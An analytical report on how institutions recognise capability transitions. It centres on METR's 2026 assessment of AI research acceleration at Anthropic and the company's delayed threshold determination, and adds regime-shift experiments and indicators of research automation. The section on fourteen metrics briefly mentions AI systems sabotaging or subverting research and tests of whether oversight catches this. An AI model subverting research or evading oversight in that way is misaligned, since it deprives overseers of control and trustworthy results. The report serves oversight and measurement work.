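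Anthropic also showed METR a private version of the report, in which it was less sure that the factor was below 2. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to 2.

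METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning and can be crossed while the danger is still low.

Anthropic made its later statements in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It first filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), then amended it twice. The amendment of 2 November also contained the third-quarter accounts, which Rijo (2026) covered under the headline *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the second amendment, Anthropic explained that it had based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted its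 statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The Mythos 5.2 assessment, which Anthropic called uncertain, does not contradict the determination made the next day, because the assessment concerned a single model and the determination concerned where the company's research was heading.

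### How long was the delay?

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took at least 118 days to say so, from 15 July to 10 November. The models could have crossed it slightly earlier, but this version of the policy had been in force for only a week by 15 July.

METR called it plausible, but not likely, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, wrote on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's own account implies no delay in recognition, because the company declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had met it.

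| View | When Anthropic crossed the threshold | Delay until 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| METR, as a possibility | By 15 July | At least 118 days |
| Cotra | By 6 November | At least 4 days |
| Anthropic | Not with current models, but it expected to | None |

Another delay, of about 12 weeks, does not depend on when the threshold was crossed. Anthropic had written by 14 August that it might be above a factor of 2, but the public did not learn of this until November. The delay was in passing on the information, because Anthropic had already observed the acceleration and begun to interpret it. The public did get a more general warning in between. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. But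 a reader of his essay could not have known how close the company's own estimate was to the threshold.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had much better access than outside evaluators usually get. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

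METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The main published evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
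| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The earlier period began at about the time of the 2024 acceleration, so its pace was already fast, and twice that pace would be a second acceleration. But the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean the pace had hardly changed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

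METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with those developers misleading. The published data are not enough to tell which is right. As in April, Anthropic's models were also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

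METR's staff found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told them of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. So the acceleration, if real, came from people working with AI rather than from AI systems improving themselves on their own.

Some details of the arrangement affect how far readers can rely on the assessment. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it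 could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other developers speed up their own work.

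This reason is believable, because the missing material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what was holding its research back, and a competitor could learn from both. But the redactions also let the company under assessment decide which evidence readers could see. METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

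The hidden evidence was not conclusive either. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The evidence also included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its determination five days later on forecasts of this kind. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

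### Why unreleased models changed the estimate

In June, Anthropic had concluded from Mythos 5 that its old trend had continued after a single jump. METR's assessment went further because it included Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit one step up at Mythos with no other change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

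Extra models help mainly because they extend the series. Suppose the old pace is 15 points a year and the new pace is 29. Two months after a jump, the scores predicted by the two paces differ by only about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After eight months they differ by more than 9. A lab that keeps its best models to itself can see those later scores, while outsiders still have only the first few months of data and can reasonably conclude that nothing has changed.

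The internal models are still consistent with some kinds of jump. The LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). A jump alone did not fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. If that is right, the lasting acceleration is well short of a doubling, and a straight line through all the points is too steep because it includes the jump, as in Anthropic's slope-ratio test in April.

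Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, and dprkay believes they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart has fewer independent observations than points.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Under the policy, a doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. In its August report, Anthropic had attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to other factors, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

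Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and some of the extra progress then comes from that purchase. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

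*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45*

In this model, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone would raise it by only about 46%, so AI would account for a little less than half of the gain even if it supplied all the extra labour. If the company bought the extra computing power because of AI, some of the remaining gain could also be attributed to AI. How the gain is attributed matters for policy, because if experiments drive much of the acceleration, a government could slow it by limiting the computing power available for them.

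Either share could count as "a substantial part". It is harder to show that the pace is double what it would have been without AI. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times its old level and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old level. The actual pace is about 1.6 times that. So someone could accept both of METR's central figures and still doubt that Anthropic had met this requirement. Anthropic avoided this problem in November by relying on what it expected to happen next.

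### Cotra's argument about labour

A doubling of progress may sound modest. Cotra argues that it implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do, in three steps:

1. **From overall progress to software.** Models improve through better software and through more computing power in training. If each has supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
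2. **From software to labour.** Software progress requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, then making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes the square of that in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimates, the gain would have to be about tenfold.

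Cotra uses "a tenfold gain" to mean that each researcher can do ten days' work in one day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in a large team have to coordinate and wait for each other. Cotra also argues that better models could speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner. If this compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

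The second step is the most vulnerable to Tadepalli's objection. If Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments in line with labour, the figure would not need squaring, and a gain of 2 to 3 times would be enough at that stage. Cotra calls the final estimate very uncertain. The extrapolation also assumes that AI will keep speeding up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

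Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from their internal models, close to the estimate of 10. This agreement is not very reassuring, because people don't judge such gains accurately. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically reported that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected such a gap. Someone can finish a minor task ten times faster without getting much more of their important work done.

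Other informed observers had expected much smaller gains. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked at four times their normal speed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's findings suggest such forecasts were too low but do not confirm the staff's figure of 12.

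### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had relied on staff opinions before. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, shows that such a survey can establish little.

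The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 45%, even though a 45% chance is a serious risk.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Checking only the worrying answers also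 corrects mistakes in only one direction, since nobody would have noticed if any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and answered too low.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. They read in its title and opening statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stricter precautions applied, and the most important table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

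Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had given a reassuring answer at once, as many as one in six of the whole research staff could have disagreed. (If a sixth of the staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.)

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Such evidence is not available for a model that only the company's staff can use, so a weak survey does more harm in that case.

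METR also criticised the argument for considering only full automation. If AI took over all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously before any researcher was replaceable. By November the concern was no longer hypothetical. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its researchers, and the next day declared the threshold met because of the pace of progress. METR had recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and finer-grained probability estimates, along with leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

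### What followed the determination

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop its research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the version of the policy introduced earlier in the year committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. These goals include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also planned ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests of its models, and better ways to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

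The record-keeping addresses a risk that Anthropic described to investors. Zinner reports that as AI does more of the work, the company could lose sight of some processes until no person or group could understand and control them. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic said it could not commit to following them on its own. In the filing of 10 November, it wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports.

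A release pause was announced on 30 November, 20 days after the determination. None of the roadmap goals described above requires such a pause, so the timing alone does not show that the threshold led to it. During a release pause, a lab can still use its newest models for research, which is where the acceleration takes place. Outsiders would have no new public models to measure, so they would find it harder to tell whether the pace inside the lab was still rising.

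## What the cases share and how AI differs

By the longest estimate, Anthropic took about four months to declare that it had met its research threshold. Israeli intelligence took almost a year to recognise that Egypt had changed its war aims, and scientists took more than five years to report the loss of Antarctic ozone. The lengths of these delays are hard to compare because events moved at different speeds. A virus can spread around the world in the time it takes to collect another October's ozone readings. It is easier to compare the steps at which time was lost.

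| Case | Change | First usable signal | Declaration | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recession | December 2007 | Payroll losses, early 2008 | 1 December 2008 | Interpreting |
| Covid-19 in Wuhan | December 2019 | Cluster of pneumonia, late December | 20 January 2020 | Interpreting |
| Covid-19 near Seattle | About 2 February 2020 | Sample of 24 February | 28 February, when officials learned of it | Observing |
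| Egypt's new war aim | October 1972 | Agent's warning, April 1973 | 6 October 1973 | Interpreting |
| Hamas's attack | Unclear | Detailed plan, May 2022 | None before 7 October 2023 | Interpreting |
| Antarctic ozone | Late 1970s or earlier | Low October readings, about 1980 | May 1985 | Interpreting |
| US productivity | About 1995 | Profits at odds with official figures, 1995 | About 1999 | Interpreting |
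| Omicron | Early October 2021 | Missing test signal, early November | 26 November 2021 | Observing |
| AI acceleration | About April 2024 | METR's tentative faster trend, March 2025 | December 2025 | Observing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | Early training results | 7 April 2026 | Interpreting |
| AI research at Anthropic | Disputed, possibly by 15 July 2026 | Private estimate, by 14 August | 10 November 2026 | Passing on |

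Most of the dates of change are later estimates, and some entries in the last column are debatable. The recession entry could be "declaring", because Bernanke suspected a recession in January 2008 and the NBER committee waits on purpose. With Mythos Preview, working out whether it was a jump or an acceleration was the slow part, and most of that work came after the announcement.

Still, in seven of the eleven cases people already had evidence of the change and spent most of the delay working out what it meant. In the cases where observing took longest, recognition came fairly soon after somebody had the right measurement. It took days in Seattle, about three weeks for Omicron, and a few months for the AI acceleration once Epoch AI had its index. The eleven cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common each kind of delay is.

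### Massey and Wu's experiments

It is hard to tell from history whether an institution reacted too slowly to the evidence it had, because nobody knows exactly how strong that evidence was. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, avoided this problem by creating regime changes in a laboratory, where every judgement had a correct answer. They were interested both in reacting too slowly, as the bicycle maker Schwinn did when it dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and in reacting too readily, as Xerox did when it moved resources into a new way of making computer chips that did not become dominant.

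In the experiments, a computer draws balls from one of two urns. The red urn, which stands for the old regime, contains mostly red balls, and the blue urn contains mostly blue ones. Each round starts with the red urn. Before each of ten draws, the computer may switch permanently to the blue urn. Participants see only the balls, and after each one they estimate the probability that the computer has switched.

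Massey and Wu varied two quantities and told participants the value of each:

- **How informative each ball is.** The urns had a 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10 split of colours. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one with a 60/40 split, and nine times as likely with a 90/10 split.
- **How often the regime changes.** The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%.

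The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the switch has happened divided by the probability that it has not. If *q* is the chance of a switch before each draw and *d* is how informative a ball is, then:

*new odds = (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × d after a blue ball, or ÷ d after a red ball*

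The fraction allows for a switch since the last draw, and *d* accounts for the colour of the ball. Suppose the balls come out red, blue, blue:

| Ball | Probability of a switch (60/40 urns, q = 2%) | Probability of a switch (90/10 urns, q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1% | 3% |
| Blue | 5% | 72% |
| Blue | 10% | 97% |

In the right-hand column, the odds after the red ball are (0 + 0.2) / 0.8 ÷ 9, or about 0.028. After the first blue ball they are (0.028 + 0.2) / 0.8 × 9, or about 2.56, a probability of 72%. Someone who saw all three balls and answered 60% in both settings would be 50 points too high in one and 37 points too low in the other.

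Massey and Wu expected people to make this kind of mistake, which they called system neglect, because the balls are more noticeable than the two quantities. If they were right, people should underreact most when changes are frequent and signals are clear, and overreact most when changes are rare and signals are noisy.

In the first experiment, 40 people judged 18 rounds each. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings, and the shortfall was largest where Massey and Wu had predicted. With 90/10 urns and a 20% chance of a switch, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 points but raised it by 12. With 60/40 urns and a 2% chance, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by 2.

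Random mistakes could explain part of this, because someone whose correct answer is close to 100% has little room to err upwards. So in a second experiment, with 32 students, Massey and Wu chose sequences whose correct final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 41% with 60/40 urns and a 5% chance of a switch. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives almost the same answer with 80/20 urns and a 15% chance. Participants still tended to answer too high in the stable, noisy settings and too low in the changeable, clear ones.

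A third experiment asked 50 students to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue as soon as the blue urn was the more likely source. In the most changeable setting with the clearest signals, they waited until the probability of a switch to the blue urn was 90% on average. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, they started predicting blue at 11%.

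### What later experiments added

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen reported the same pattern in 2011 among people forecasting demand for a product. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues repeated two of that study's conditions at universities in Texas and Michigan (*Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, 2023). When the underlying level of demand never moved, participants should have ignored their latest forecasting error, but they adjusted their next forecast by 37% of it in Texas and 29% in Michigan. When the level moved a lot, they should have adjusted by 94% of the error but adjusted by about 79% at both universities.

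In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu ran the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner. On average, participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as 3.7% and a 10% chance as 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. The journal's editors caution that other habits, such as a pull towards the average setting in the experiment, could produce the same behaviour.

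Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 rounds each in a single setting and told them after every round when the switch had happened. The pattern weakened slightly, but average performance did not reliably improve. Participants learned most when signals were clear and when the best response in one round also worked well in the next. Li and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is usually later and more ambiguous. A central banker may see only one or two recessions in a term.

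Larger stakes do not remove the problem either. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested 16 signal strengths on 500 people. Participants read too much into signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and too little into stronger ones. The paper found a similar pattern in more than five million transactions in a sports betting market and in the prices of options on the US stock market.

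But the pattern has limits. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* (Seifert, Ulu and Guha, 2023) found it in pricing decisions only when people started with a low probability of a change. According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026), people who neglect several features of a situation at once can overreact to both weak and strong signals. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when asked to judge the present state but overreacted when asked to revise forecasts.

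### Four explanations tested against the cases

**System neglect** fits some of the cases well. Forecasters underreacted in AI, a changeable field where systems kept beating benchmarks sooner than the benchmarks' designers expected. So did most governments in February 2020, when the situation was changing by the week and China had already locked down Wuhan. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign also fits, because severe pandemics are rare and the early evidence was weak.

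It fits the Fed badly. Recessions are also rare, and early GDP figures are noisy, so the Fed should have been prone to overreact in 2008, but it was late. Participants in the experiments also knew both quantities, which institutions never do. Nobody can say how often Egypt changes its war aims, so people can easily decide afterwards that the setting was stable or changeable, whichever fits the outcome.

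**A dominant frame**, or shared set of assumptions, could explain most of the cases in which people were slow to interpret the evidence. Wuhan's officials thought the virus came only from animals at a market, Israeli analysts thought Egypt would wait for aircraft, and the Fed's staff expected a mild slowdown. If frames caused the delay, we would expect some people with much the same information to have read it differently, and in Israel and at the Fed some did.

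Some institutions were probably late because their frames were too hard to disprove. Having a frame cannot be the fault in itself, since the people who were right had frames too. South African laboratories recognised the missing signal because they had learned from Alpha what it could mean, and Greenspan expected computers to raise productivity. Israeli analysts could always decide that Egypt needed more aircraft, whereas the South African laboratories could check their suspicion by sequencing eight samples.

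Only one case has direct evidence that **earlier false alarms** delayed recognition. The analyst responsible for Egypt testified that the quiet end to the build-up of May 1973 was one reason for discounting the build-up in October. False alarms may also have played a part before Hamas's attack, when officers pointed to earlier activations of SIM cards, and among the Fed's staff in the 1990s, who knew that people had mistaken a recovery for a better trend before. Nothing in the record suggests that they delayed recognition of the ozone loss or the 2024 AI acceleration. Trusting a source less after it has been wrong is often reasonable, but the error in 1973 was to count a postponed attack as a false alarm.

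**Missing data** explains the cases where observation was slowest, because recognition came soon after the measurements. It cannot explain why people with the same figures disagreed. In Wuhan and the United States, data were missing partly because of what officials already believed. Wuhan's rules for confirming cases and the US rules for testing left out the patients who could have proved officials wrong. A belief can therefore create a gap in the data that then seems to support it.

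### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In the classic experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who had learned the outcome judged it more likely and changed their minds about which facts were relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect. FORRT's replication-tracking page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the experiment and two failures. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence, since people who think the past held no surprises may expect too few in the future.

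The table's dates for the first usable signals are the most exposed to this bias. They are more trustworthy when somebody recorded a concern at the time, as METR did in March 2025 and Anthropic did in its private estimate of August 2026. The ozone date is less trustworthy because it relies on later memories and on satellite figures that NASA afterwards corrected.

Written warnings can also mislead. If fifty analysts each predict a different disaster and one of those disasters happens, a historian who starts from the disaster will find the warning that was right and miss the other forty-nine.

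Choosing cases because they went wrong also makes institutions look worse than they are. Economists can avoid this by counting every recession. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The consensus of private-sector economists predicted only five of 153 recessions in advance, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported. According to the study's abstract, forecasters usually knew that a recession year would be different, but they badly underestimated the fall in output until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were about as bad as private ones, and both also missed strong booms, so reluctance to give bad news cannot be the whole explanation.

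These figures show that forecasters are normally slow to recognise recessions. They do not show the same for epidemics or wars, and predicting a recession is harder than recognising one that has begun.

The early recognitions only partly answer the objection. Ozone, productivity and Omicron show that institutions do not always fail, and they allow a comparison between observers of the same change. But these cases also entered the record because of how they ended, and luck helped in all three. If productivity growth had stayed slow, Greenspan's doubts about the official figures in 1995 would not count as an early recognition. The record omits most attacks that a timely warning prevented, and many false alarms. The cases can therefore show how a delay arose, but not how often a particular remedy would have prevented it. They do not refute Betts's view that no reform can eliminate surprise.

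### Where AI differs

Any lesson for AI from these cases is an inference, and some of the experimental findings probably apply better than others. Since 2024 AI has gone through an acceleration, a jump and probably a second acceleration. In a field that changes this often, people are likely to underreact to clear evidence, but they may still overreact to noisy evidence, such as a slope ratio that depends on two models. Anthropic can meet its threshold through what it observes or what it expects. Fan and colleagues' result suggests that the company may be too slow to accept an acceleration that has already happened and too quick to forecast one.

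The biggest difference is that a frontier lab produces the change it is supposed to recognise. The British Antarctic Survey did not make CFCs, and Israeli intelligence did not plan Egypt's war. A lab knows when it is training a larger model or has found a better method, much as statisticians in March 2020 knew why the economy was about to shrink. A lab should therefore recognise a change sooner than most of the institutions in the table, and it can also slow the change down.

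Massey and Wu suggested that people with an interest in the old regime might react more slowly than people who profit from the new one. A lab has both kinds of interest, because a more capable model attracts customers and investors, while crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny and extra work. Labs might therefore announce new capabilities quickly and crossed thresholds slowly. Anthropic's announcements in 2026 give this only weak support. The company took six weeks to announce Mythos Preview and about 12 weeks to reveal how close it might be to its research threshold, but it then declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had met it.

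AI also differs from the older cases in its commercial secrecy. Secrecy caused delay in some of those cases too. Israeli officers, for example, avoided raising the alert partly because Hamas might have realised that they were listening. In AI, though, evidence of a change can help competitors produce the same change. Details of how Anthropic sped up its research could help another developer do the same, whereas the British ozone readings could not have helped anyone destroy more ozone. Some secrecy may therefore be justified on safety grounds, but a company can also use that argument to withhold evidence it would rather not publish for other reasons.

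Finally, a lab can use a new capability before outsiders can measure it. Several groups could measure Antarctic ozone or sequence Omicron without each other's permission, so one could notice what another had missed. Nobody outside a lab can test an unreleased model unless the lab allows it, while the lab's staff may be using the model to build the next one.

As a lab's research speeds up, outsiders would fall further behind even if the lab always reported after the same delay. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, outsiders whose information is 12 weeks old will underestimate that length by a factor of about 1.6. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, they would underestimate it by a factor of about 2.6.

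## Indicators and alarm rules for an AI capability transition

How long outsiders take to notice a capability jump inside a lab depends partly on which indicators they watch. If AI systems begin to speed up a lab's research, the lab first devotes more of its computing power to running its own models. Its algorithms then improve faster, a better model finishes training some months later, and the public can test that model only after its release. Effects on the rest of the world, such as a rise in newly found software flaws, mostly come last.

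An AI capability transition here means either a capability jump or an acceleration. The table lists the main indicators in roughly the order they would show an acceleration.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who sees it first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and spending | Resources that go into research | The lab | Rises for many other reasons |
| Internal research metrics | How much research AI does, and how well | The lab | Each lab defines its own |
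| Staff surveys | What researchers think AI adds | The lab | People overestimate their gains |
| Controlled productivity trials | Time that AI saves on given tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Slow and increasingly hard to run |
| Benchmark indices | Scores on many tests combined | The lab, then the public | Tests become too easy |
| Time horizons | Length of task a model can complete | METR and the lab | Few very long tasks |
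| Real-world incidents and discoveries | Effects of AI in use | Often the public | Late, and depends on how hard people look |

The order in which the indicators change depends on what causes the jump. A jump that comes from training a larger model would appear first in spending and then in benchmark scores, while the amount of research that AI does might not change at all.

### Fourteen metrics for research automation

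Benchmarks show what AI could do in research. They don't show how much of a lab's research it actually does, or whether people can still check the results. To fill this gap, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics:

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; computing power needed to reach a given score |
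| Surveys | Staff views on what AI adds; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing power's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval |

Several indicators in the last row are among the easiest to collect because companies already track them for their budgets. If the computing power a lab uses to run models for its own staff grows faster than the computing power it uses to serve customers, AI may be doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary growth.

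Spending is harder to interpret, because computing power's share of a lab's spending can rise without any extra automation. If a lab spends 60 on computing power for research and 40 on staff and everything else, a 50% rise in the price of computing power increases its share from 60% to 69%, assuming the lab buys the same amount. The number of researchers can mislead in the other direction. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI can make researchers more valuable until it can replace them, so a lab might keep hiring until shortly before that point.

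They also warn that many of the metrics are lagging indicators of automation. These metrics can still give early warning of model progress, because researchers use the automation to build the next model.

A more serious problem is that progress may not rise in proportion to automation. Suppose AI takes over half of all research work and does it in almost no time. The other half takes as long as before, so research goes twice as fast. Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and 95% twenty times. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the speed, as the first 50% did, but looks like a small step on a chart of the share automated.

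Many of the 14 metrics concern oversight more than speed, and some are most useful together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Both companies published figures on research automation in autumn 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

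The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but a different rating model might have given different numbers. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a sample, or by having one fixed model rate both months. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude probably also speeds up work that people lead, so the 26% share is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

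*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

This success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Suppose agents complete 60 of 100 easy tasks. Researchers then also give them 100 hard tasks, and the agents complete 20. The success rate falls from 60% to 40%, although the agents now complete 80 tasks instead of 60. The rate could also rise without the agents improving, because researchers learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Testing agents on the same set of tasks every month would avoid both problems until the agents could do all the tasks.

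The two figures do not allow a comparison between the companies, because one is a share of all research work and the other is a success rate on selected tasks. Each is more useful for tracking one company over time, provided the company keeps its method the same.

The amount of code is an even rougher guide. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but taking the eightfold figure at face value could overstate it several times over.

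### Surveys and controlled trials

Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside a lab, but respondents have to guess what they would have achieved without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

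A constant bias would matter less for an alarm, because the trend would still be roughly right. But METR's respondents gave their estimates for 2025 and 2026 at the same time, so the reported rise depends on their memory. A lab could do better by asking the same people every few months. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of the work more soberly than the people doing it.

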